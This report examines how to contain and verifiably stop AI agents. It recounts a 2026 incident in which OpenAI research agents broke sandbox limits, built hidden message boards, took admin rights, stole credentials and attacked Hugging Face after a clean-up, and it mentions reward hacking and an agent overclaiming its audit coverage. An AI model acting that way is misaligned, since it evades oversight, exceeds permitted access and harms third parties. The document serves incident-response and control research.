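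Ordinary software can have this problem too, which is why Nelson and colleagues want the root cause fixed before a restart. But engineers at Knight could delete Power Peg and confirm that it was gone. A tendency in a model has no single line of code to delete, and a model that behaves well in tests may behave differently in a new situation. Chen and colleagues warn that blocking an action stops one event but doesn't show that anyone has fixed its cause.

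Advanced agents might also resist containment in ways that a company's plan does not cover. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) considers scenarios in which containment only gains time. In one, the agents are individually unsophisticated but hard to eradicate as a group, because they are widespread, copy themselves and adapt to avoid removal. Computer worms, which also copy themselves, are a partial precedent. The proposed responses escalate from closer monitoring and isolating particular systems to shutting down networks, denying access to computing power and coordinating between countries. No single company could carry out the most drastic of these. The scenarios are meant for planning and do not show how likely such an event is.

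The case for ordinary incident response is much stronger for containment than for recovery. The company's existing security team can disconnect the purchasing agent, pause its queues and withdraw its permissions, and these steps work the same way whether the cause is a bad update, a misleading note or the model itself. Before anyone restarts the agent, however, the team needs to know whether the same model would place the same order when glove stocks are low, which they can't learn by restoring a clean backup and changing passwords.

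## A halt that did not hold: OpenAI's agents in July 2026

In early July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents in its research environment had taken control of an internal server. It replaced the server, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the flaw they had used. It resumed its tests on 7 July. The next day agents were passing messages to each other through the new server. By 11 July they had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

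OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared the same day and mainly covers 7 to 13 July. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 agent transcripts, far more text than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident, and METR warns that the model made errors and may have described the agents too charitably.

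### Warnings in May and June

Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox. The agents could install software through Artifactory, a package storage program that OpenAI ran on its own servers. On 12 May an agent in training needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in Artifactory asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login, so they could do this without breaking in.

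By 26 May agents had broken through the restrictions on internet access. Around that time an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden access, but OpenAI does not say what the team did about them. On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory.

A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can find and exploit software flaws, and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI's own account is milder, saying that with hindsight some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

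### The clean-up of 4–6 July

Late on 4 July the agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it unavailable. While restoring it on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised account, programs the agents had installed and changes to the settings. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. OpenAI also removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the requests agents could make. It reported the flaw to Artifactory's developer the same day.

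*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* (Willison, 2026) dates all these steps to 4 July. Willison compiled the timeline from an OpenAI conference talk. OpenAI's later report spreads the work over 5 and 6 July.

The responders' findings mention one unauthorised account, but OpenAI's timeline lists two, created nine minutes apart. Rebuilding the server was a good decision because it should have removed both, even if the responders knew of only one. Cloudflare's intruder, by contrast, still had a spare account after the company disabled the first.

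However, the response dealt with a compromised server but not with the agents' behaviour. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about it or see why the messages mattered. The halt may also have been partial, since METR reports only that OpenAI paused "a number of" evaluations.

At first the repair seemed to work. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July, and the earliest run in METR's transcripts began at about 21:00 UTC. About three hours later, at 00:06 on 8 July, an agent reached a public website.

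### A new message board within a day

The agents now left messages in the names of folders instead of in files, as they had before. METR found that agents had started one board by 17:00 on 8 July and a second, which became the main one, at about 23:00. The agent that started the second board didn't know about the first. It had decided that its task was impossible, noticed that other agents were using the same server, and asked them for ideas.

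OpenAI's timeline puts the first message written this way at 16:01. According to METR, the agent behind the main board discovered that it could create folders and posted a message roughly seven hours later. The 16:01 entry may therefore be one of its test folders.

Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shared them on the board. Agents broke into the company's production systems the next day. They eventually ran commands on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

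The accounts differ on the agents' motive. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Hugging Face's technical timeline, concludes that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, according to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also says the agents were searching for solutions. METR found that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring software worked. They had already found a way to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got them. If METR is right, hiding the solutions better would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

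### Hugging Face cuts off access

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR suspects that an outside process killed them but doesn't know what it was, and OpenAI's report gives no explanation. Activity fell, but the intrusion continued, and agents copied Hugging Face source code early on 13 July.

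Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents that day. It also asked Modal, a cloud provider, to remove them from a customer's system that they were using as a base. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the last action Hugging Face recovered was at 14:14 UTC, after its security team had cut network access.

In METR's transcripts, one agent mistook the error for an overloaded service and decided to wait for it to recover. Another considered making a new token. A third posted on the message board that its token no longer worked. The agents had lost their access to Hugging Face, but they still had their tasks and were still running on OpenAI's computers.

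Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company had removed the intruder's footholds, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the affected credentials. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents had attacked it, so it could not ask their operator to shut them down.

When the company tried to use AI to investigate, commercial models refused to analyse the logs because they contained attack commands, so the company used GLM-5.2, a model it could run itself. METR's researchers had a similar problem until OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the cybersecurity filters. Responders who plan to rely on a model should test beforehand whether it will analyse evidence that contains attack commands.

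### OpenAI stops the runs

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected its data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about Artifactory |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the active ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July, 00:55 | Responders delete the administrator account |
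| 20 July | OpenAI blocks all new ExploitGym runs and tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |
| 23 July | Staff report that all workloads using the main model's family have shut down |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version from the same family |

Willison dates the first contact to 16 July. The main model was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to this model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol.

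More than five and a half hours passed between the alert on 19 July and the first attempts to stop the runs. In that time, agents took control of more of OpenAI's research infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets. Early on 20 July, responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI later removed Artifactory from this part of its research environment.

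One run on 19 July shows how residual state can pass from one model to another. Agents using a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access. They could make new credentials whenever they needed them, so revoking one would not have kept them out. The key was probably stolen on 13 July, so it doesn't explain why the clean-up a week earlier had failed, but any later clean-up had to remove it.

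On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also seen the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's server. OpenAI thus learned that both companies were investigating the same incident. Willison says the credentials were "already revoked", but OpenAI's report confirms this for only two of them.

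On 23 July, staff reported that the whole family was shut down. They had missed one version, possibly because it had received little traffic, and it was not shut down until 29 July.

### What could have carried the behaviour over

The table covers the clean-up of 4–6 July, because that was the halt after which the behaviour resumed.

| State | Did the clean-up remove it? | What the reports say | Undetermined |
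|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Largely | OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials and stopped giving new workloads the shared login | whether any older credential helped the agents in July |
| Messages | Yes, on the rebuilt server | OpenAI told METR that the switch to a fresh server erased them all | whether OpenAI also wiped a second Artifactory server, where agents had exchanged messages since 17 June |
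| Access to the shared service | No, only restricted | agents could still use Artifactory to install software | how OpenAI tested the restrictions before the restart |
| Outside accounts | No step reported | in May agents had used six exposed Hugging Face tokens, and OpenAI has no evidence of a link to the July attack | whether those tokens still worked in July |
| Trained habits | No | the main model was active both before and after the clean-up, and similar behaviour had increased during training | how much of the July behaviour came from training |
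| Tasks and rewards | No change reported | ExploitGym ran before and after, and it included tasks that no model had solved | whether solvable tasks would have prevented the behaviour |

Revoking credentials could not close the new message channel. Willison describes the channel as needing no login, and METR says it needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages. OpenAI had left the agents able to install packages because their work required it.

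The old messages are a less likely explanation than the trained habits. METR traced the main July board to one agent's own discovery, and that agent didn't know about the other board in the same run. But METR saw only one transcript from before the wipe, so it relied on OpenAI's word that the messages were gone.

### Habits learned in training

OpenAI trained the main model with *reinforcement learning*, which makes rewarded actions more likely. According to Willison's timeline, this training began on 11 June, when the model could use Artifactory and read the messages that earlier agents had left. Deleting those messages in July did not undo anything the model had learned from them.

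OpenAI later reviewed its training records and found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for breaking the rules. In one task, an agent had to recreate a hidden software library by testing how the library behaved. The agent broke into where the library was stored, copied the original and received a reward. In one of the training runs behind the main model, agents probed systems outside the task more as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed fairly steady, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

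OpenAI thinks the messaging grew out of legitimate teamwork training, in which agents used an approved tool to share work. Some of its other models also learned to improvise channels, though rarely. Shutting down one family of models may therefore leave the behavior in the company's other agents.

These habits are in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so they survive even a restart with an empty memory store and new credentials.

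### The same impossible tasks

In OpenAI's tests, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. METR cites the benchmark's creators, who think 30–40% of the tasks are impossible. The longer OpenAI let an agent work, the more likely it was to join the board. An agent with an impossible task and several days to work had the same reason on 8 July as in June to look for a way around the rules.

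The reports do not show whether the habits or the tasks mattered more, because the same model, test and shared service all returned at the same time. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, and it could not run the main model because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

In preliminary tests that OpenAI ran afterwards, the tendency to attack systems outside the task during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when a model ran with the instructions and runtime of a commercial OpenAI product. This suggests that difficult tasks don't always lead to such attacks. But OpenAI doesn't say which model it tested, and a tendency that instructions suppress may return if someone changes the instructions. Neither report describes a more direct test, which would give both solvable and impossible tasks to the main model and to a model without the same training, on identical servers.

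### What OpenAI changed in its incident response

By 26 August OpenAI had connected its monitoring of models' written reasoning to an alert system that aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the teams can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June the on-call staff knew about the message board but let the run continue. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

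OpenAI was still developing a tool to stop evaluations across the company by task, type of agent or type of workload, and a system to end them automatically if nobody answers a page. It was also adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its response plan. Unauthorised coordination between agents would be one trigger for escalation. The plan would set out which teams must take part and who may pause activity, isolate systems or approve a restart.

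OpenAI now decides on restarts one workload at a time, with conditions on the network, the instructions, monitoring and review. Its report does not specify how long, or on which tasks, a restarted agent must behave well before staff can conclude that the old behaviour has stopped.

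## Proving that the agent has stopped

On 23 July OpenAI's staff reported that a whole family of models had shut down, but they had missed one version. A fuller list would have prevented that mistake. A report on a distributed agent can be wrong even when the list is complete and every entry is true.

Suppose an operator queries two services to check whether they hold any work from the purchasing agent. Both correctly report an empty queue, because the ordering service sent its last job to the delivery service a second ago and the job has not arrived yet. A moment later it arrives, and the delivery service books a van. Querying both services at the same instant would not have helped, because the job was in transit and in neither queue.

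### A consistent snapshot

*Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) gives the standard solution. A *consistent snapshot* records the state of each service and the messages travelling between them so that the parts fit together. To show what goes wrong otherwise, the paper uses the example of two programs passing a single token back and forth. If an observer records the first program while it holds the token, then records the channel just after the program has sent it, the record shows two tokens. If the observer records the empty channel first, then records the program after it has sent the token, the record shows none. The second error matters more to an operator stopping an agent, because the record omits work that is still in progress.

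The method uses a *marker*, a special message that carries no work:

1. The service that starts the snapshot records its own state. It then sends a marker to every service it can send work to, before sending them anything else.
2. When another service receives its first marker, it records its own state, records the channel that the marker came through as empty, and sends out markers in the same way.
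3. If a service has already recorded its state when a marker arrives, it records that channel as holding every message that came through between those two moments.

In the example, the delivery service might start the snapshot while the van job is on its way:

| Event | What the services record |
|---|---|
| Ordering sends the job to delivery | nothing yet |
| Delivery starts the snapshot and sends a marker to ordering | delivery's queue: empty |
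| Ordering receives the marker and sends one back | ordering's queue: empty; channel from delivery: empty |
| Delivery receives the job | nothing yet |
| Delivery receives the marker | channel from ordering: one job |

The channel delivers messages in order, so the marker cannot overtake the job. The snapshot therefore shows two empty queues and one job in transit.

A snapshot may show a combination of states that never existed at any one moment. Chandy and Lamport prove that it is still useful for testing a *stable property*, a condition that stays true once it becomes true. If the snapshot shows the condition, the condition holds when the recording ends. Otherwise, the condition was false when the recording began but may have become true since.

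A timer can add work to an agent's empty queues at 02:00, so the absence of queued work is not a stable property of an agent that has one. Having every service refuse the old permission is stable as long as nobody removes the refusals. An operator who wants lasting proof that the agent has stopped therefore has to change what the services accept as well as record what they hold.

The method also requires channels that lose no messages and services that pass on markers, and a glove supplier's service is unlikely to pass them on. Saved copies of an agent's state are no substitute. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) bases its model of agent checkpoints on the same theory but leaves out messages in transit, to match how coarsely the agent systems it studied save their state.

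### Idle processes and live permissions

Dijkstra and Scholten's method detects *termination*, when every process is idle and no messages are in transit. An agent can reach termination without quiescence, or quiescence without termination:

| | The agent's permission can still cause an effect | It cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Some process is running | a thread is about to send a payment | the shared subagent is working only for the repairs team |
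| Every process is idle | the 02:00 timer is set | nothing is left to run or to act |

An operator who waits for every process to terminate may wait forever for a subagent that another team needs, or may conclude that the agent has stopped while a timer that could restart it is still set.

A service's counters can mislead in the same way. Santos-Grueiro tested this in NATS, another system that programs use to pass messages. He let NATS hand a message to an application, paused the application's code before it acted, and then emptied the queue. NATS's counters showed no messages stored, waiting for delivery or waiting for acknowledgement. All three counts were correct, but in all 30 trials the code still published its result when he resumed it. In 30 more trials, he waited for the code to finish before treating the clean-up as complete, and no late result appeared. The NATS maintainers regard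 the behaviour as intended, since the counters cover only NATS itself.

### The cut and the fences

Zhu and Wang's protocol accounts for messages in transit, as a snapshot does, and also makes every service refuse the old permission.

It starts with a central ledger, a durable record of which permissions the company has granted. Each permission has a version number. To stop the purchasing agent, the operator retires the current version, say version 7, and the ledger moves its counter to 8. This entry is the *cut*. From then on, the ledger rejects any request to issue, delegate or widen a permission under version 7. Nobody can use version 8 without a separate grant. If the controller crashes and repeats its request, the ledger returns the same cut.

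The same transaction freezes two lists. The first contains every place where the permission could be used, including runtimes, outside services and the gateways where effects commit. It can omit individual timers and tasks, provided that each one would show up at a listed place. The second, *T*, contains every message that one place has sent to another under version 7.

The cut changes only the ledger, so a worker that already holds a job under version 7 can still carry it out. Each service therefore also needs a fence. Software at the service checks that the cut is genuine, then writes the fence into the service's own log. Like the check on Kleppmann's fencing tokens, the fence has to work when the service accepts an effect.

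Let *b* be the fence's position in that log and *k* the position at which the service decides on an effect under version 7. If *k* comes after *b*, the service must reject the effect. If *k* comes before *b*, the effect may go ahead, but the service must later write a receipt for it at position *r*:

*k < b < r*

The receipt records the effect, the permission it used, and the log positions of the cut and the fence. It has to come last because it refers to the fence. All three entries are in one log, so nobody needs to compare clocks at different companies to establish their order. Some effects will occur after the cut but before the fence reaches the service, and receipts record these effects too.

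Each message on *T* then needs exactly one final outcome. Either a listed place accepted it, a fence rejected it, or it expired under a deadline that a service enforces. The test is

*messages sent = T = messages settled*

The check compares the IDs of sent and received messages, not just the totals, because one lost message and one counted twice would cancel out. Once a destination accepts a message, it has to account for the resulting task. Channels that deliver in order can use markers to separate messages sent before the cut from later ones. Other channels need messages numbered without gaps.

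When a place has dealt with its share, it signs a report listing the fence, the receipts, the messages sent and settled, any work still open and anything the place could not determine. Work that used version 7 can continue only if it has switched to another sufficient permission, as the shared subagent's work might. Everything the report cites must already be in the log when the place signs, so nobody can fill a gap afterwards.

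A separate verifier combines the reports. They can arrive in any order, and duplicates don't affect the result. If one place signs two different reports for the same cut, the verifier records a conflict rather than replacing the older report with the newer one. If every check passes, the verifier issues a certificate for that cut and that version of the permission.

### A fence on real software

Santos-Grueiro built a fence for Kafka, the message system in which a paused write had survived the deletion of its permission. It blocks new writes under the old permission, tracks writes that have already passed their check, and reports success only when those writes have finished.

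With Kafka's ordinary deletion, a server that had not yet received the change accepted a forbidden write in all 10 trials. The fence prevented this in all 10 of its trials. A cruder version that held up every write on the server also prevented forbidden writes, but it delayed unrelated work. The narrower fence let unrelated writes finish while an old one was still pending.

The protection reduced writes per second by roughly 15–19% in a small test deployment. It covered one type of write on a fixed group of servers, and a company would have to maintain the extra code as Kafka changes.

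### Three verdicts

| Verdict | What the verifier has | What the operator does next |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | all the required evidence, with no contradictions | relies on the certificate |
| Not quiescent | proof of at least one live path | closes that path |
| Indeterminate | no proof of a live path, but missing or conflicting evidence | gets the evidence or isolates the place |

The verifier looks for live paths first. If the scheduler still lists the 02:00 reorder, the verdict is "not quiescent" even if the courier hasn't replied, because no reply could change it.

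Suppose the reorder is gone and the courier's system hasn't responded for an hour. It may have deleted the delivery task, or it may be holding the task until a van is free. The operator can't tell which, and another hour of silence wouldn't help. For this reason, Zhu and Wang's protocol never treats a timeout, exhausted retries, or confirmation from most of the other services as success.

Elapsed time does count as evidence when a service enforces an expiry. If the payment provider refuses a token after 15:00, the token is useless from then on, whether or not anyone replies. The operator must still be able to trust the provider's clock, and must deal with any work started or new tokens obtained with the old one.

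*Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation* (Abak, 2026), an individual's draft posted with the IETF, an internet standards body, treats missing evidence as proof of neither a successful stop nor a failed one. It also separates four facts that a dashboard might combine as "stopped": the company sent the instruction, the service received it, the service applied it, and somebody observed the result.

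Because the protocol is so strict, the company may never get a certificate if one listed service never comes back online. The protocol is designed to avoid false certificates, and it guarantees an eventual certificate only if every place recovers and supplies its evidence.

### Seventeen cases on a local ledger

Zhu and Wang wrote a working version of the ledger, fence and verifier and ran it through 17 cases with expected outcomes fixed in advance. In the central comparison, a late effect went through after a cancellation, with or without a cut, and only a fence stopped it. In all five runs, a separate worker process had scheduled the effect before the controller acted, so the difference must come from the fence. The fence also held when the ledger restarted after the fence went up, and when a process tried to act on an outdated copy of the ledger that it had read before the cut, both of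 which were harder cases.

All 17 cases had the expected outcome. Six ended as quiescent, three as not quiescent and two as indeterminate. The other six had different kinds of outcome, such as the refusal of a forged message record. In one quiescent case, the service had accepted one effect before the cut and another between the cut and the fence. The verifier issued the certificate only after both effects had receipts.

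A second program, which shared no code with the first, checked the 17 recorded traces and reached the same result on each. The researchers then altered traces in 44 ways, for example by changing when a message was sent so that it came after the cut. They recalculated the checksums each time, so the altered traces looked intact. The checker rejected all 44, which shows that it examined what the records meant instead of relying on the checksums.

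These tests all ran on a local ledger with no outside provider, and their effects were harmless entries in a file. The same researchers designed the protocol, the cases and the checker. With one or two runs per condition, the tests show that the program does what its design requires, but not that a payment company or a courier could supply the same evidence. The Kafka fence is better evidence that a real service can enforce such a rule, but it covers only one service and doesn't provide a cut across several companies.

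### Is the list of places complete?

Zhu and Wang prove that the verifier never issues a false certificate if nine assumptions hold. Some are common in security engineering, such as signatures that nobody can forge. Others are much harder for a company to meet. Every effect has to pass through a fence, and every handoff between places needs a unique ID that the ledger can freeze at the cut. The hardest assumption to check is that the list of places is complete.

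If the company leaves a place off the list, the verifier does not expect a report from it. Every other check can pass, and the company gets a certificate while the agent can still act through the missing place. The protocol alone cannot detect the omission. Santos-Grueiro's checker has the same limit. It returns no verdict when a known path lacks evidence, but it cannot detect a path that nobody recorded.

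A company can start building the list while the agent is running. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the environment record all the work each agent starts or delegates, including schedules and the permissions they use. A shutdown controller works from these records, which the agents must not be able to change. The records cover only work that passes through the environment. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a detector for unapproved agents on employees' computers but leaves agents that run entirely in the cloud to other controls. A company would probably have to combine several inventories and investigate any differences between them.

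An agent's own list of what it has left running is weak evidence that it has stopped. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) includes a code audit in which GPT-5.6 Terra never opened 25 of the 100 files. Its report described what it had covered without mentioning the unopened files. An agent could omit a timer in the same way, even if it had no reason to hide one.

Abak identifies two mistakes in how companies use such lists. One is to build the list from the replies, which omits any service that never replied, so every service on the list has confirmed the stop. The other is to treat an empty list as a confirmed stop. If a faulty search finds no services, software may report that every service has confirmed, because none has failed to. The draft therefore requires a separate count of instructions that had no targets, and requires the company to say whether it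 has verified that the list is complete or only declared it to be.

Blocking all network traffic except to listed gateways prevents the agent from reaching unlisted services, but it doesn't stop work the agent sent out before the block. A company could also test its inventory in a drill by having someone set a harmless timer in an unusual place without telling the people who compile the list.

Even if the list is complete, the proof depends on accurate reports from the places on it. A valid signature shows who made a report, but the report can still be false.

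### Services that cannot be certified

Suppose the courier gives no list of its tasks, cannot refuse an old permission, enforces no expiry and issues no final receipt. Zhu and Wang compare a situation in which the courier's system holds no work from the agent with one in which it holds a delayed job that will book a van tonight. The operator can observe exactly the same things in both.

The verifier has to treat the two situations alike, as in Liu and colleagues' proof about revocation notices. It will therefore either wrongly report that the agent has stopped in the second situation or never confirm that it has stopped in the first. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the odds of each verdict would be the same in both situations. The only safe verdict is "indeterminate", however many times the operator asks.

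The service has to offer something more, and sometimes it already does. Santos-Grueiro found an example in GitHub, where programmers review and merge changes to code. An agent tool for GitHub could merge a change but could not require that it still be the version a reviewer had approved. Checking the version first left time for someone to modify the change before the merge. GitHub's own interface can merge a change only if it is still the approved version. With that condition, GitHub refused all 25 changes that had been modified since the review and merged all 25 that had not.

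He then followed one such control through each of 20 operations. The programming libraries kept it in all 20, but the tools built for agents kept it intact in only 11. An operator should therefore check a service's own interface before concluding that the service can't supply the evidence.

### What the certificate leaves out

A certificate for version 7 means that no listed service will accept a new effect under that version. It doesn't undo earlier payments or show that the agent finished its task, and other people may still know what the agent told them.

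The certificate doesn't cover the memory store either. If someone grants version 8 the next morning and the restarted agent places a new order based on its old note about the gloves, the certificate for version 7 is still correct because the new order used version 8.

The same applies to behaviour that comes from the model. Even if OpenAI had held a valid certificate for its agents' old permissions on 6 July 2026, new runs would still have started with newly granted access to the package server, and the agents could have used that access to build another message board.

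A certificate also covers only the arrangements that the verifier examined. If the company changes the list of places or the software that enforces the fences, it needs a new cut and new evidence.

### The 14:00 example, completed

Suppose the company has a permission ledger and can put fences on its own systems. The payment provider checks every token with the issuer and can look up past payments. The courier, where a delivery subagent may have booked a van for the gloves, only acknowledges cancellation requests. At 14:00 the operator could proceed in this order:

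1. Retire the agent's permission in the ledger. This blocks new subagents and freezes the lists of places and messages.
2. Put up the fences, starting with the gateway for orders and payments. Leave the payment tool waiting for its reply.
3. Disable the agent's account, then revoke its refresh token, the payment token it passed on and any tokens made from that one.
4. Stop the memory manager. From outside the runtime, copy the memory store, the list of subagents and the IDs of remote tasks.
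5. Delete the whole series of 02:00 reorders and remove any message it has already put on the queue.
6. Use a separate login to ask the courier to cancel the delivery task, and keep checking for an outcome.
7. Kill the private subagent's container. Withdraw the purchasing agent's delegation to the shared subagent, but leave that subagent running for the repairs team.
8. Kill the runtime once the payment reply has arrived or timed out.
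9. Quarantine the note about the glove order, then collect the signed reports.

The evidence for each item might look like this:

| Item | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payment in flight | a receipt showing acceptance before the fence, and the provider's record that the payment is final | accounted for, and the money is spent |
| 02:00 reorder | the deleted series, a scheduler log with no gaps, and a queue with no visible or hidden messages | closed |
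| Payment token | the issuer's record of every token made from it, and proof that the provider and each gateway now refuse them (stage C4 of a revocation) | closed |
| Private subagent | the host's record that the container ended, and an outcome for every message it sent | closed |
| Shared subagent | the withdrawn delegation, and proof that its remaining work uses only the repairs team's permission | closed for the purchasing agent, still running |
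| Delivery subagent at the courier | an acknowledged cancellation request | unknown |
| Note in the memory store | a saved copy and a quarantine record | outside the certificate |

If an operator had only the three reports from 14:05 (cancellation acknowledged, token revoked, process exited), the verifier would return "not quiescent" as soon as it read the scheduler's list. After the nine steps, no live path is known, but the courier's row is still unknown, so the final verdict is "indeterminate". That verdict will not change by the next morning if the courier sends nothing more.

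To change it, the courier would have to provide an authenticated record that the delivery task and anything it started have ended, and confirm that its system refuses new requests under the old delegation. Until it does both, the company should assume that the delivery is still going ahead.

If the operator left the courier off the list and ran the protocol again, it would produce a certificate, but the proof behind that certificate would not apply because the list would be incomplete. The operator can truthfully tell managers that the company's own systems and the payment provider now reject the agent's permission, but can't yet say that the agent has stopped.
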